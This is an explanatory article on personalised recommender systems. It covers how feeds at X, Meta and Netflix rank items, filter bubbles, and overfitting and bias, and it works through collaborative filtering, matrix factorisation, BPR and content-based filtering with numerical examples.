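# Personalised recommendation and AI assistants: filter bubbles, overfitting and unintended bias

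## What personalised systems do and what can go wrong

A recommender system is software that selects items for a person from a larger stock and ranks them. The items may be videos, news stories, songs, shoes or other people's posts. Amazon ran the first large one online in the late 1990s and Netflix followed in 2000, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*. Social media companies mostly adopted them in the 2010s. A system is personalised when its output depends on data about the individual user, so two people who open the same app at the same moment see different things. Beyond the main feed, Instagram also uses machine-learned ranking to decide which comments appear, which notifications count as important and whom a user might tag in a post, according to Meta's *Journey to 1000 Models* (2025). More recently, chatbots have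 begun keeping notes on earlier conversations and using them to personalise their answers.

Personalisation exists because nobody can look through everything on offer. Netflix had about 18,000 videos at the time of its 2006 prize for better predictions, and considering each for one minute would have taken 300 hours. Large social platforms hold billions of items. Even people who see only the accounts they follow can't keep up. Instagram reported that in 2016 its users saw 30% of the posts in their feeds. Platforms therefore need a rule for choosing what to show. They could show the newest items first, but personalisation relies on a person's past behaviour, on the assumption that it is a better guide than recency. Companies also have a commercial motive to personalise. According to a Knight First Amendment Institute comparison of five platforms' feeds, they tune their feeds to raise measures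 such as session length and return visits, because they treat those measures as proxies for the attention they sell to advertisers.

### One request, from the tap to the retraining

X, formerly Twitter, has published code for its For You feed, and a May 2026 release lays out the steps that produce the feed.

When a request arrives, the software first fetches the person's recent actions (likes, replies, reposts) and the list of accounts they follow. The next step, retrieval, makes a rough selection from a worldwide stock of posts, small enough for the later steps to handle. X selects recent posts from followed accounts and uses a similarity search to find posts from accounts the person doesn't follow. Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, the person's own posts, posts from blocked accounts, posts containing muted words, and posts the person has already seen.

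Next, a neural network uses the person's history to estimate how likely they are to take each of fifteen actions on each remaining post, including a like, a reply, a click, a block and a report. The software multiplies each probability by a weight, which is positive for likes and reposts and negative for blocks, mutes and reports, and adds up the results to get a score. It lowers the scores of additional posts by the same author so that one prolific author doesn't fill the feed. It then sorts the posts by score and keeps the highest-ranked. After a last check for spam, violence and deleted posts, the software sends the feed to the phone with advertisements added.

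The number of items kept at each stage differs from product to product. Meta describes retrieval systems that cut billions of items to thousands and then to a few hundred, within hundredths of a second. In Meta's *Instagram Explore AI system* (updated June 2026), retrieval fetches up to 1,500 photos and videos, a fast model keeps the best 100, and a slower, more complex model puts those in order. For the Video tab on Facebook, Meta's *Facebook Video AI system* says about 1,000 items remain after the first cut. The common design is to run a model that needs little computation over many items, then one that needs more over the few that remain. If retrieval leaves out an item, no later stage can add it back, however much the person would have liked it.

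On the bus, the person reads one post for twenty seconds, likes another and scrolls past the rest. The service logs these responses. The new like joins the history that a later request will fetch, so the feed can change even if the model doesn't. Over a longer period, engineers retrain the model on the pooled logs of many users, which changes its estimates for everyone. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) bases its whole analysis on this feedback loop, in which the system determines what people see, their reactions become the next training data, and small distortions can compound with each cycle.

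### What the system has to go on

Most of the log is implicit feedback, meaning behaviour that the software treats as a sign of preference, such as letting a video about knee surgery run for four minutes. Explicit feedback is a direct statement of what someone thinks, such as tapping "not interested" or answering a survey question.

Systems can collect far more implicit feedback, such as whether someone watches or skips a video, than anyone would give in surveys. The Knight First Amendment Institute's essay on recommendation describes a hypothetical TikTok user who spends an hour a day in the app for four years, watches videos that average twenty seconds, and skips half of them. The company would hold records of that person's response to more than half a million videos. But behaviour is hard to interpret. A video may have played while nobody was watching. A post that got no click may have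 bored the person, or may have been too far down the screen to be seen.

Meta asked randomly chosen viewers of Facebook Reels, its short-video feed, to rate from 1 to 5 how well the video they had just watched matched their interests. *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) compares their answers with the rules of thumb that Meta had previously used to infer interest. Only 48.3% of the videos those rules marked as a match were a match according to viewers. A model trained on the survey answers raised this figure to 63.2%, which means that more than a third of the videos it marked as a match were still not one. The share of true matches identified rose from 45.4% to 66.1%. These are Meta's figures about its own product, and people who answer surveys differ from people who don't, which Meta tries to correct for by weighting the responses.

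Engagement means measurable activity, such as clicks, replies, shares and viewing time. If a woman finds a post infuriating, reads it twice and forwards it to her sister with a rude remark, the long view and the share count as strong engagement, even though she disliked the post. Companies know that engagement is a stand-in for what they would prefer to optimise for, which is people who are content and come back next year. But according to the Knight essay, nobody has a good way to connect that outcome to the choice of one post at one moment, whereas engagement can be measured within seconds for every item. The essay also reports that people engage with fewer than 1% of the posts recommended to them on most platforms, and a little over 5% on TikTok, so the predictions are not uncannily accurate.

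Systems throughout this field use embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a user or an item, placed so that similar things lie close together. If each list had only two numbers, the first for cooking and the second for football, a keen baker might be (0.9, 0.1), a video on sourdough (0.8, 0.0) and a match report (0.0, 0.9). The software scores how well a person and an item fit by multiplying the numbers pairwise and adding the results, which gives 0.72 for the sourdough video and 0.09 for the match report. Real embeddings are much longer (256 numbers in the small model that X released), and their numbers are unlabelled and learned from users' behaviour by methods for predicting taste. X's similarity search for posts by strangers computes this same sum across a very large number of posts.

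### The filter bubble

The best-known complaint about personalisation dates from 2011, before most of the systems just described, when Eli Pariser, an American activist who had led the campaign group MoveOn.org, published *The Filter Bubble*. He told The Marginalian (*The Filter Bubble*, 2011) that the term meant "the personal universe of information that you live in online", which personalised filters construct for each user. He objected that the things people are likely to click on, such as sex, gossip and whatever touches them personally, aren't the things they need to know. He thought it was worse that users couldn't see the filtering happen.

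Eli Pariser's evidence for filter bubbles was mostly anecdotal. In WNYC Studios' *The Filter Bubble*, he described two people who searched for "BP" during the company's oil spill. One got news of the spill and its environmental consequences, and the other got stock tips. In a New York Times article of May 2011, which the history site Who Built America? reprints in part, he conceded that such filtering was fairly harmless for consumer products, but he worried about its effect on democracy, which depends on citizens who encounter more than one point of view.

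The concern about filter bubbles was never only political. Pariser told The Marginalian that Netflix's method of prediction was conservative. In his example, a viewer is certain to rate one film four stars and has an even chance of rating another five stars or one. The second film's average is three, so a system that ranks by expected rating always puts the safe film first, and the viewer loses the chance of finding a favourite.

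*Echo chambers, filter bubbles, and polarisation*, a 2022 literature review from the Reuters Institute, distinguishes echo chambers from filter bubbles by their cause, though people often use the terms interchangeably. Following Jamieson and Cappella's 2008 book, it defines an echo chamber as "a bounded, enclosed media space" that can magnify the messages inside it and shield them from rebuttal. This definition covers any cause, so a man who buys one partisan newspaper, listens to one radio station and has dropped every friend who argued with him lives in an echo chamber even if he doesn't own a phone. The review defines a filter bubble as an echo chamber that ranking algorithms produce without any active choice by the user. Many researchers use the term more broadly, for any narrowing that personalisation causes. In that sense, a music service creates a filter bubble if it offers a listener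 only piano pieces after a month of piano listening, even though no opinions are involved.

The difference between echo chambers and filter bubbles affects how researchers can measure them. An echo chamber covers everything a person reads, hears and watches, so data from one platform can't show that someone is in one. A partisan on X, for example, may watch the BBC every evening. Researchers can look for a filter bubble on a single service, but they have to separate the effect of personalisation from what the user would have chosen anyway.

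Even with that settled, researchers mean different things. Hartmann, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *A Systematic Review of Echo Chamber Research*, set out to explain why the field disagrees about whether echo chambers and filter bubbles exist, and traced much of the disagreement to definitions and measures. Albert, Leysen and colleagues, in *Are We Studying the Same Filter Bubble?* (2026), then asked where exactly each study looks for the bubble. They found 116 relevant empirical papers from 2011 to 2024 and analysed 40 of them closely. They picked the 40 to bring out the variety of approaches, so their review is no guide to how common each approach is. Three meanings recur:

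- **The algorithm narrows exposure.** The bubble is in the list on offer. Michiels and colleagues (2023) measured the range of topics and political leanings in what two news websites recommended.
- **The user's behaviour narrows.** The bubble is in what people click, watch or buy. Anwar and colleagues (2024) simulated users over time and measured the variety of what they consumed, both within one person's diet and between people.
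- **Preferences are reinforced.** The bubble is in what people want. Gausen and colleagues (2022) ran a simulated social network under four different algorithms and looked at the effect on the users' preferences.

The range of stories a reader is shown can narrow while their reading and tastes stay the same. Suppose a news app offers a reader forty stories a day on ten subjects in January, but by June all forty are about football, gardening or local politics. The reader never opened stories on anything else, even in January. A researcher who compares the stories offered in the two months will report a filter bubble, while a colleague who studies the reader's clicks, or asks what they would like to see, will report none. Neither is mistaken, because they are measuring different things.

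Reinforced preferences are the sense of "filter bubble" closest to an echo chamber, since in both cases people become more settled in what they already liked or believed. Albert and colleagues distinguish the two by cause. The recommender system drives the change in a filter bubble, while the user's own selection drives it in an echo chamber. Researchers who observe the same hardening of views can therefore still disagree about its cause.

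### Overfitting and bias

Overfitting means fitting the accidents of past data so closely that predictions about new cases get worse. Suppose a new customer of an online shop buys a tent, a torch and a birthday card with a whale on it. A simple model would predict an interest in camping. A more flexible one could account for all three purchases by adding an interest in whales, and so recommend whale mugs. It would fit the past purchases better but predict the next one worse. Recommender systems run this risk constantly because, even when their logs are large, any one user has encountered only a tiny fraction of the stock. People describe a similar problem when they say they have "poisoned" their YouTube recommendations by watching a few out-of-character videos. A service that correctly learns that someone loves football and then shows them nothing else is too narrow, but it has not overfitted,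 because its predictions are still good.

"Bias" has two distinct meanings. In statistics, it means systematic error, which repeatedly goes in the same direction. Items at the top of a list attract clicks because of their position, so a model that treats every click as a sign of liking will overrate whatever it happened to put first. The whale card was an accident, and a longer purchase history would outweigh it. More clicks of the same kind would not correct the overrating of top items, because the new clicks would be skewed in the same direction.

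The other meaning of bias is unfair treatment of a group, judged by how a system ought to behave. De Pasquale and colleagues make a similar distinction between bias, as distortion in what the system learns, and fairness, as a matter of how people want it to act. Distortion and unfair treatment often occur together. If a service has few users from a minority, its model predicts their tastes less well, so they get poorer recommendations and use the service less, which leaves it with even less data about them.

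Each problem can also occur alone. The inflated scores at the top of a list need not harm any group, and a group can be harmed even when every score is exactly right. For example, a music service could accurately score singers from one region slightly below the rest because of listeners' habits. Since attention concentrates at the top of the list, ranking would turn that small difference in scores into a large difference in exposure, and the singers from that region would go nearly unheard.

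A personalised service can treat groups differently without anyone intending it, and without any record of who belongs to which group. Some years ago, Netflix subscribers complained that the company seemed to choose film thumbnails by race. Black viewers, for example, saw a picture of two minor characters who were Black. Netflix replied that it does not ask users for their race. According to the Knight essay, the complaint and the reply are compatible, because software can infer something close to race from viewing history.

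## Collaborative and content-based filtering

Software can infer something close to race from a viewing history because many people share the same patterns of taste. Collaborative filtering uses those patterns directly. It predicts what a user will like from the behaviour of other users, and it needs no information about the items. Content-based filtering predicts what a user will like from the properties of items that user liked before, such as the words in a news story, and it needs no data from other users. Most large services now combine the two, but each narrows people's choices differently, which is easiest to see when each is used alone.

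### Predicting from people with similar taste

An early version of collaborative filtering ran on Usenet, a worldwide collection of discussion boards with more than 8,000 groups by 1994. In *GroupLens*, Resnick, Iacovou and colleagues (1994) asked readers to rate each article from 1 to 5 after reading it. Their software then predicted how much each reader would like the articles they hadn't opened. The predictions were based on the assumption that people who agreed in the past will probably agree again.

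Breese, Heckerman and Kadie (2013), in *Empirical Analysis of Predictive Algorithms for Collaborative Filtering*, a paper that first appeared in 1998, wrote the calculation in a general form:

predicted rating = user's mean rating + Σ [similarity × (other user's rating − other user's mean)] ÷ Σ |similarity|

The sums run over the other users who have rated the item. The formula subtracts each person's mean because people use the scale differently. A 4 is high praise from someone who averages 2 but carries no information from someone who gives everything a 4. Resnick and colleagues measured similarity with the Pearson correlation, a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two people's ratings rise and fall together on the items both have rated.

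Suppose three people have rated some films, and the software has to predict what Ana will think of film D.

| | Film A | Film B | Film C | Film D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5 | 4 | 1 | ? |
| Ben | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Cal | 1 | 2 | 5 | 1 |

Ana's mean is 3.33, so her three ratings lie 1.67 above it, 0.67 above it and 2.33 below it. Ben's mean for the same films is 3.67, and his ratings lie 1.33 above, 0.33 above and 1.67 below. To get the correlation, the software multiplies these deviations film by film and adds the results, which gives 6.33. It then divides by 6.36, the square root of the product of the two sums of squared deviations (8.67 for Ana and 4.67 for Ben). The correlation is 0.996, so Ana and Ben agree almost perfectly. Cal's deviations are Ana's with the signs reversed, so the correlation between Ana and Cal is −1.

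Ben gave film D a 5, which is 1 point above his mean of 4 over all four films. Cal's rating of 1 is 1.25 points below Cal's mean of 2.25. Weighting these differences by each person's similarity to Ana gives a sum of (0.996 × 1) + (−1 × −1.25) = 2.246. Dividing this by the total of the similarities, ignoring their signs, gives 1.13. Adding that to Ana's mean of 3.33 gives a predicted rating of 4.46.

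A plain average of Ben's and Cal's ratings for D would have been 3. Cal disagrees with Ana about everything but contributed slightly more to the prediction than Ben did, because reliably opposite taste is good evidence of what Ana will like. Resnick and colleagues pointed out that a reader who misunderstands the scale and gives the best articles a 1 still helps the software predict other readers' ratings.

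The result is sensitive to small choices. If the programmer takes Ben's and Cal's means over the three shared films only, the prediction for Ana rises to 4.83. The prediction also rests on very little evidence. When two people have only two films in common, their correlation is exactly 1 or −1 whatever their tastes, unless one of them gave both films the same rating. Breese and colleagues noted that the method does poorly when few ratings overlap, and tried several repairs. One was to fill in a neutral or slightly negative rating wherever only one of the two people had rated an item. Another was to give less weight to items that nearly everybody has rated, because a shared liking for something universally liked is weak evidence of similar taste. They tested the methods on visits to Microsoft's website, television viewing and film ratings. Correlation was one of the two most accurate approaches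 under a wide range of conditions.

People may also have similar tastes in one subject, such as technical articles, but different tastes in another, such as jokes, so Resnick and colleagues kept a separate table of ratings for each discussion group.

The same arithmetic works with items instead of people. *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems* (Koren, Bell and Volinsky, 2009) uses the example of *Saving Private Ryan*, whose neighbours are the films that tend to get similar ratings from the same viewers, perhaps other war films or other films with Tom Hanks. To predict how someone will rate the film, the software looks up how that person rated its neighbours.

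### Matrix factorisation

Neighbour methods can compare two people only through things that both have rated. If two viewers love slow courtroom dramas but have never rated the same film, there is no correlation to compute. Matrix factorisation avoids this problem by giving every user and every item an embedding (a list of numbers) and learning all the embeddings together from the whole table of ratings. The two courtroom fans can then end up with similar embeddings through the many other viewers whose ratings overlap with theirs.

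The prediction has four parts:

predicted rating = overall mean + user offset + item offset + dot product of the user's and item's vectors

The offsets adjust for generous raters and widely liked films. In an example from Koren and colleagues, the average rating across all films is 3.7 stars. *Titanic* tends to get 0.5 stars more than the average film, and Joe, a critical viewer, tends to give 0.3 stars less than the average person. The estimate of Joe's rating for *Titanic*, before considering his particular tastes, is therefore 3.7 + 0.5 − 0.3 = 3.9 stars.

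The dot product, used earlier to match the baker with the sourdough video, then adjusts the estimate for taste. Suppose each vector has two numbers, one for romance and one for spectacle. *Titanic* has (1.0, 0.4). Joe has (−0.6, 0.5), meaning he dislikes romance and somewhat likes spectacle. The dot product is (−0.6 × 1.0) + (0.5 × 0.4) = −0.4, which lowers the prediction to 3.5.

The software sets these numbers by stochastic gradient descent, starting with small arbitrary values and correcting them one rating at a time. Suppose Joe gives *Titanic* 5 stars, 1.5 more than predicted. The software multiplies this error by a small step size, say 0.1, to get 0.15. It adds 0.15 times the film's vector to Joe's vector, and 0.15 times Joe's old vector to the film's. Joe moves to (−0.45, 0.56) and *Titanic* to (0.91, 0.475). Joe now looks a little less hostile to romance, and *Titanic* looks a little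 less romantic and a little more spectacular, since a viewer with Joe's tastes enjoyed it. Even with the offsets unchanged, the new prediction is 3.76, closer to 5. The software goes through all the ratings repeatedly, correcting the offsets too, and applies a penalty on large numbers to reduce overfitting.

An alternative is to hold the item vectors fixed and solve for the best user vectors, then hold the user vectors fixed and solve for the best item vectors, and repeat. Each step has an exact solution, and many computers can share the work because each user's vector can be solved separately.

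In a real system the numbers have no labels, but people can sometimes recognise what they represent. Koren and colleagues plotted films by the first two numbers their model had learned from Netflix ratings. One axis ran from lowbrow comedies and horror films aimed at young men to serious films with strong female leads. The other ran from quirky independent films to mainstream formula films. The model learned these distinctions from users' star ratings alone, without any information about genre, cast or audience.

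The three belonged to the team that won the Netflix Prize. Their winning entries combined more than 100 sets of predictions, most of them from variants of matrix factorisation, and they concluded that the method is superior to classic neighbour methods. It is also easy to extend. For example, they let the offsets and the user's vector change over time, because a fan of psychological thrillers may prefer crime dramas a year later. A user's average rating can also shift, they note, for example because another member of the household has started using the account.

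### Learning from clicks

Services mostly learn from clicks rather than ratings, and a missing click is ambiguous. *BPR* (Rendle, Freudenthaler et al., 2012; first published in 2009) explains a flaw in the obvious approach of training a model to predict 1 for every item the user clicked and 0 for everything else. The items marked 0 are the ones the system will later have to rank, so a model flexible enough to fit its training data perfectly would predict 0 for all of them and couldn't rank them.

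Their method, Bayesian Personalized Ranking (BPR), trains on pairs of items instead. If a user clicked item *i* but not item *j*, BPR assumes that the user prefers *i* to *j*. It assumes nothing about the order of two items the user clicked, or of two items the user didn't click. The model, which can be an ordinary matrix factorisation, gives each item a score for that user, and BPR turns the difference into a probability:

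probability that the user prefers *i* to *j* = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of *i* − score of *j*))

If the scores are 1.2 and 0.4, the difference is 0.8 and the probability is 0.69. Training adjusts the vectors to raise the probabilities for the observed pairs. Each adjustment is proportional to how far the probability falls short of 1, which is 0.31 for this pair but only 0.02 for a pair whose scores already differ by 4. Since only the difference counts, the overall mean and the user's offset cancel out, so whether Joe is a harsh critic doesn't affect the order of two films.

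A customer who has bought 50 of a shop's 10,000 items gives 50 × 9,950 = 497,500 pairs of one bought and one unbought item. Because there are so many pairs, Rendle and colleagues drew them at random instead of working through them in order, and found that the model converged much faster. In their experiments, matrix factorisation trained this way ranked items better than the same model trained by the usual methods.

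Bayesian Personalised Ranking (BPR) assumes that a user prefers each item they chose to each item they didn't. This is often false for an individual pair. Someone who bought a passable kettle may not have seen the better one on page six of the results. The method relies on such errors averaging out over many pairs, and they won't if the shop always puts the same kettles on page one.

BPR is an older method that has become a standard baseline for judging new ones. In *Revisiting BPR*, Milogradskii and P (2024) examined publicly available implementations and found departures from the original design that reduced the performance of some by up to 50%. When they implemented the method faithfully and tuned its settings, it came close to the best recent methods. On a large music-listening dataset, it beat Mult-VAE, a newer neural-network method, by 10% on a measure that gives more credit for relevant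 songs near the top of the list. Some reported improvements over BPR may therefore be due to comparisons with faulty implementations.

### Content-based filtering

In *Content-based Recommender Systems*, Lops, de Gemmis and Semeraro divide content-based filtering into three steps. The software describes each item in a form it can calculate with, builds a profile of the user from items they liked or disliked, and compares that profile with items they haven't seen.

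For text, the usual description is a list of tf-idf weights, one for each word in a fixed vocabulary. The name stands for "term frequency, inverse document frequency". A word gets a high weight in an article if it occurs often there and in few other articles:

weight = times the word occurs in the article × log (number of articles ÷ number of articles that contain the word)

Suppose one article in a collection of 1,000 contains "the" 40 times, "said" 6 times and "tariff" 3 times. Every article contains "the", so its weight is 40 × log 1, which is 0 (using logarithms to base 10). Half of the articles contain "said", so its weight is 6 × log 2, or about 1.8. Only ten contain "tariff", so its weight is 3 × log 100, or 6. The rarest word dominates the article's description, as it should. The software then usually scales the weights so that their squares add up to 1. Otherwise, long articles would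 have larger weights because they contain more words.

Pazzani and Billsus, in *Content-based Recommendation Systems*, show the word weights for a real news story about an energy plan in California. The highest went to "util" (the stem of "utility"), "power" and "megawatt", and a person could guess the subject from those three. But the method discards the order of words and so loses their context. In another of their examples, a steak house's description says "there is nothing on the menu that a vegetarian would like". A system that looks for the word "vegetarian" would count this in the restaurant's favour. According to Lops and colleagues, word counts also rarely hold enough information to model someone's taste in jokes or poems.

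The profile can take several forms, such as a single vector that combines the articles a person liked and disliked, or a classifier trained on that person's past reactions to predict whether they will like something new. To compare two vectors, systems often use cosine similarity, which is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. For tf-idf weights, it runs from 0, when two texts share no weighted words, to 1, when they use the same words in the same proportions. A word missing from both articles, such as "football", does not make them more similar. Pazzani and Billsus consider this a good property for text, because articles should count as similar when they are about the same topic, not when neither mentions it.

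Liu, Shivaram and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Empowering Users with Greater System Control Affect News Filter Bubbles?*, built a recommender for American political news that draws on 40,000 articles from 41 sources. Each article has one or more of eleven topic labels, such as immigration or taxes, and a stance score from −2 (extreme liberal) to +2 (extreme conservative). The software represents each article as tf-idf weights over a vocabulary of 3,000 words.

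Each user has a separate logistic regression classifier. It multiplies each word's weight by a coefficient learned for that user, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability that the user will up-vote the article. After each up-vote or down-vote, the software adjusts the coefficients by gradient descent, much as matrix factorisation adjusts its vectors, and picks a new article. If a reader up-votes a story full of the words "border" and "asylum", the coefficients for those words rise, and other stories that contain them rank higher. If the reader skips a story, the coefficients don't change.

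The classifier supplies only part of the final score. The system also holds two short vectors for each user, one for interest in each of the eleven topics and one for political stance on each. It takes the cosine similarity between these and the matching vectors for the article, and combines everything:

score = 0.4 × classifier's probability + 0.6 × average of the topic similarity and the stance similarity

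Suppose the classifier gives one article a probability of 0.9, but its topic and stance similarities are only 0.2 and 0.1. Its score is 0.36 + 0.09 = 0.45. Another article has a probability of 0.5 and similarities of 0.8 and 0.9, so it scores 0.20 + 0.51 = 0.71. The second article ranks higher, which shows that the user's recorded interests and politics can outweigh the prediction based on votes. The initial values of both vectors come from a questionnaire.

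### How each method narrows

Over-specialisation means that a system recommends only things that closely resemble what the user already liked. It follows directly from content-based scoring, which gives high scores to items that resemble the user's profile. Lops and colleagues give the example of a user who has rated only Stanley Kubrick films and will get recommendations for more films of that kind. Greater accuracy doesn't help, because, as they observe, a "perfect" content-based system would rarely find anything novel.

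Collaborative filtering can recommend items unlike those a person already likes, because it draws on other people's tastes, which cross subject lines. If many Kubrick fans also love a certain baking programme, the software can recommend it to another Kubrick fan, even though no word in the two descriptions connects them. Resnick and colleagues considered a similar case on Usenet, where fans of each American football team had their own discussion group. A good article by Buffalo Bills fans about a game against the Dallas Cowboys would never reach Cowboys fans if it stayed in the Bills' group, but it could reach them through collaborative filtering in a shared group.

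Collaborative filtering's weakness is popularity bias, the tendency to recommend popular items more than users' tastes warrant. Koren and colleagues illustrate the neighbour method by counting votes. The software finds three people who liked the same films as Joe. All three also liked *Saving Private Ryan*, so it recommends that first, and two liked *Dune*, so that comes second. A film that only one of them has seen can get at most one vote, even if it would suit Joe better. Pairwise training has a related problem. Rendle and colleagues noted that an item many users have clicked is the preferred item in a huge number of pairs, so it would dominate training if the software processed all the pairs at once. Drawing pairs at random spreads these out, but a popular item is still preferred in more of them than an obscure one.

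A popular film's advantage isn't all bias. When *Titanic* gets an extra half star for everyone, that may be a fair estimate of how much people enjoy it. The bias comes from films the software has too little data to judge. An obscure film may be just as good, but with two ratings instead of two million, the software's estimates for it will barely have moved from their starting values. Low early ratings can also be hard to correct. Resnick and colleagues noticed that if an article's first few ratings are too high, more people read it and correct the mistake, but if they are too low, the people who would have liked it may never open it. Popularity bias can also grow through a feedback loop as a system retrains on its own results.

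Different measures detect the two kinds of narrowing. A content-based service might recommend only Kubrick to a Kubrick fan and only gardening to a gardener, so each person's list has little variety but the two lists have nothing in common. A collaborative service with strong popularity bias might recommend the same twenty hits to both people, and those hits could span a dozen genres. Researchers would detect the narrowing in the content-based service by measuring variety within each person's list, and in the collaborative service by measuring differences between people's lists.

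The worry that these methods might divide people is as old as the methods. Seventeen years before Eli Pariser's book on the filter bubble, Resnick and colleagues wrote that readers might choose articles only from people who shared their interests. They feared "a fracture of the global village into many small tribes". They thought some splitting was inevitable and even desirable, since nobody could read everything, but that it was important for ideas to still pass between groups. They had some hope that this would happen, because many people would belong to several groups and many groups would soon disband.

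### The cold start problem

A recommender system has a cold start problem when it must make predictions about a user or an item it has little or no data on. A new service has this problem with all its users and items.

Collaborative filtering alone cannot score new items. The Usenet system showed no predicted score for an article until somebody had rated it. In matrix factorisation, a film that nobody has watched has no ratings from which to learn its vector. Resnick and colleagues noted that each reader has an incentive to wait for other people's ratings. In a trial with four people, they had to drop a busy film discussion group because no participant was willing to read a quarter of each day's articles. Content-based filtering can score an article as soon as it has text, which suits news, where a story may be stale before enough people have reacted to it.

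New users are a problem for both methods. All four people in the Usenet trial found that the predictions took time to become useful. A service can show newcomers whatever is popular, but that builds in popularity bias from the first day. It can also draw on indirect evidence, such as browsing history, or on personal details. Koren and colleagues describe an extension of matrix factorisation that gives attributes such as gender, age group, postcode and income level their own vectors, and adds these to the vectors of users who have those attributes. A new user then starts with predictions typical of people with the same attributes, in effect a stereotype, which the software corrects as it gathers evidence.

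Another solution is to generate an artificial voting history from users' answers to questions. Liu and colleagues asked each user how far they agreed with one statement on each of the eleven topics, such as that abortion should be legal in most cases, and how much each topic interested them. If a user's answer corresponded to a stance of −2 on abortion, the software treated 25 articles on abortion with a stance of −2 as up-voted and 25 with a stance of +2 as down-voted. If the user was neutral, it treated neutral articles as up-voted and articles from both extremes as down-voted, with half the usual weight.

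This gives the classifier training data before the user's first vote, but the 25 down-votes are rejections that the user never made. Someone who holds firm views on abortion but likes to read the other side's best arguments starts with a model that predicts they will dislike such articles, so the system narrows what it offers before they have voted. They can correct the model by voting, but only if the system shows them some of those articles.

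### Hybrids in current use

The two-tower model is the standard hybrid for retrieval, the first rough selection from a large stock of items. Matrix factorisation looks up a stored vector for each user and item, so it has none for new ones. A two-tower model replaces these lookups with two neural networks. One computes a vector from data about the user, such as recent actions and language, and the other computes a vector of the same length from data about the item, such as its text, images, author and age. Engineers train both networks together on records of past behaviour so that the dot product of the two vectors is high when the user engaged with the item. As in collaborative filtering, the networks learn from other users' behaviour, but an item's vector depends on its properties, as in content-based filtering. The model can therefore produce a usable vector for a new video before anyone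 has watched it.

The design also saves computation. The two networks don't interact until the final dot product, so the service can compute the item vectors in advance. When a request arrives, it runs only the user network and searches for the item vectors that give the highest products. X uses this method to find posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. The drawback is that the model can't process a particular user and item together, which is one reason services pass the items it finds to a slower ranking model.

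More recently, companies have begun building recommenders on language models, the technology behind chatbots. These models are trained on text about films, songs and places, so they contain information about content that a table of clicks lacks. One approach gives each item a short code, learned from its content so that similar items have similar codes. The model then generates the next item's code as it would the next word in a sentence. *GenRec* (Li, Houthooft and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google has adapted a language model in this way for YouTube, and that Spotify has done so for podcasts.

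At Netflix, Li and colleagues built GenRec, a system that first writes out a member's history as text, including what the person played, for how long and on which device, and what they gave a thumbs-up. Because space is limited, it describes long plays and thumbs-ups in detail, summarises binges and leaves out very short plays. This shortened the text from about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) to about 1,700 with almost no loss of accuracy, which reduced running costs to about a third.

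The language model processes this text once and produces a single vector that summarises the person's tastes and current situation. A final layer combines that vector with a learned embedding for each title in the catalogue to score each title. This is faster than writing out recommendations word by word, and it means GenRec can't recommend a film that Netflix doesn't have. As in matrix factorisation, there is a vector for the person and one for each title, but the person's vector now comes from a text description of what they did.

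Netflix first adapts an openly available language model to its catalogue and its members' behaviour, then trains it specifically to rank titles. It repeats this second phase more often than the first to keep up with new releases and changing tastes. Separate models estimate which kinds of viewing go with long-term satisfaction, for instance because they lead members to return or to explore more of the catalogue, and the second phase gives examples of that viewing extra weight.

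The team compared GenRec with Netflix's existing ranker, which relies on thousands of hand-built features. On past data, GenRec scored 1.6% higher on a measure that rewards placing the title a member chose near the top of the list. Its second training phase used about one-fortieth as many labelled examples as the existing ranker, although that comparison leaves out what the model had learned in the first phase. In a four-week experiment on about 10% of Netflix's traffic, the company's main online metric rose by 0.006%. The increase was statistically significant, and Netflix considers it meaningful at its scale, but no individual viewer would notice it.

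Li and colleagues report that off-the-shelf language models also recommend globally popular titles too often, presumably because people have written so much more about them. A new film with little written about it is at a disadvantage even before anyone has watched it. GenRec's training on members' behaviour is partly meant to correct this, and the software can add more detail about new releases to the model's input text. The published results measure accuracy and the effect on Netflix's online metrics, but they don't compare how popular or varied the two systems' recommendations were.

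## Overfitting: learning the record instead of the person

A recommender system has only a record of a person's past behaviour to work from, and that record is nearly always thin. *Time to Split* (Gusak, Volodkevich and colleagues, 2025) describes eight public datasets used to test recommenders. In the fullest dataset, which contains film ratings, the average user had rated 166 of 3,416 films, or just under 5%. In the sparsest, from online shopping, the average user had interacted with eight of 25,593 products, or 0.03%. The researchers had removed the least active users before calculating these figures.

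People use "overfitting" for three problems. A model can treat chance patterns in a short record as the person's taste. A profile can still include an interest the person has lost. Researchers can also tune methods to a benchmark until the scores reflect the benchmark more than the methods. Each problem needs its own remedy, and a remedy for one can make another worse.

### Fitting a few ratings exactly

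Matrix factorisation describes each user with a list of numbers, often dozens of them. If a user has rated fewer films than the list has numbers, the software can usually find values that reproduce every rating exactly, whatever the ratings are.

Suppose Mia has rated two very similar films, whose vectors are (1.0, 0.4) and (0.9, 0.5). She gave the first a star more than expected and the second a star less, perhaps because she was tired on the second evening. The only pair of numbers for Mia that fits both ratings exactly is (6.4, −13.6). With that pair, the model predicts that she will rate a third film, with the vector (0.5, 0.9), 9 stars below the expected rating on a five-star scale.

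The model's training error for Mia, its error on the ratings it learned from, is zero. To detect overfitting, engineers set some ratings aside before training and measure the model's error on those, called the held-out error. As a model becomes more flexible, its training error keeps falling, while its held-out error typically falls for a while and then rises as the model begins to overfit.

The usual remedy is regularisation, a penalty on large numbers. Instead of minimising only the squared errors, the software minimises

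squared errors + λ × sum of the squares of the user's numbers

where engineers choose λ (lambda) by trying several values and keeping the one with the lowest held-out error. With λ = 0.1, Mia's vector becomes (0.54, −1.10), and the prediction for the third film is a sane 0.7 stars below expectation. The model no longer reproduces her two ratings. It treats most of the gap between two near-identical films as noise.

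The effect is easiest to follow with a single number per user. Let it stand for a taste for horror, and let every film in question be equally a horror film. If a user's ratings of *n* such films deviate from the expected ratings by various amounts, the value that minimises the penalised error is

estimated taste = sum of the deviations ÷ (n + λ)

With λ = 4, someone who has rated one horror film 2 stars above expectation gets an estimate of 2 ÷ 5 = 0.4, while someone who has done the same for twenty films gets 40 ÷ 24 = 1.67. Without the penalty, both would get 2. With λ = 1,000, even the second person would get only 0.04, and the model would barely personalise.

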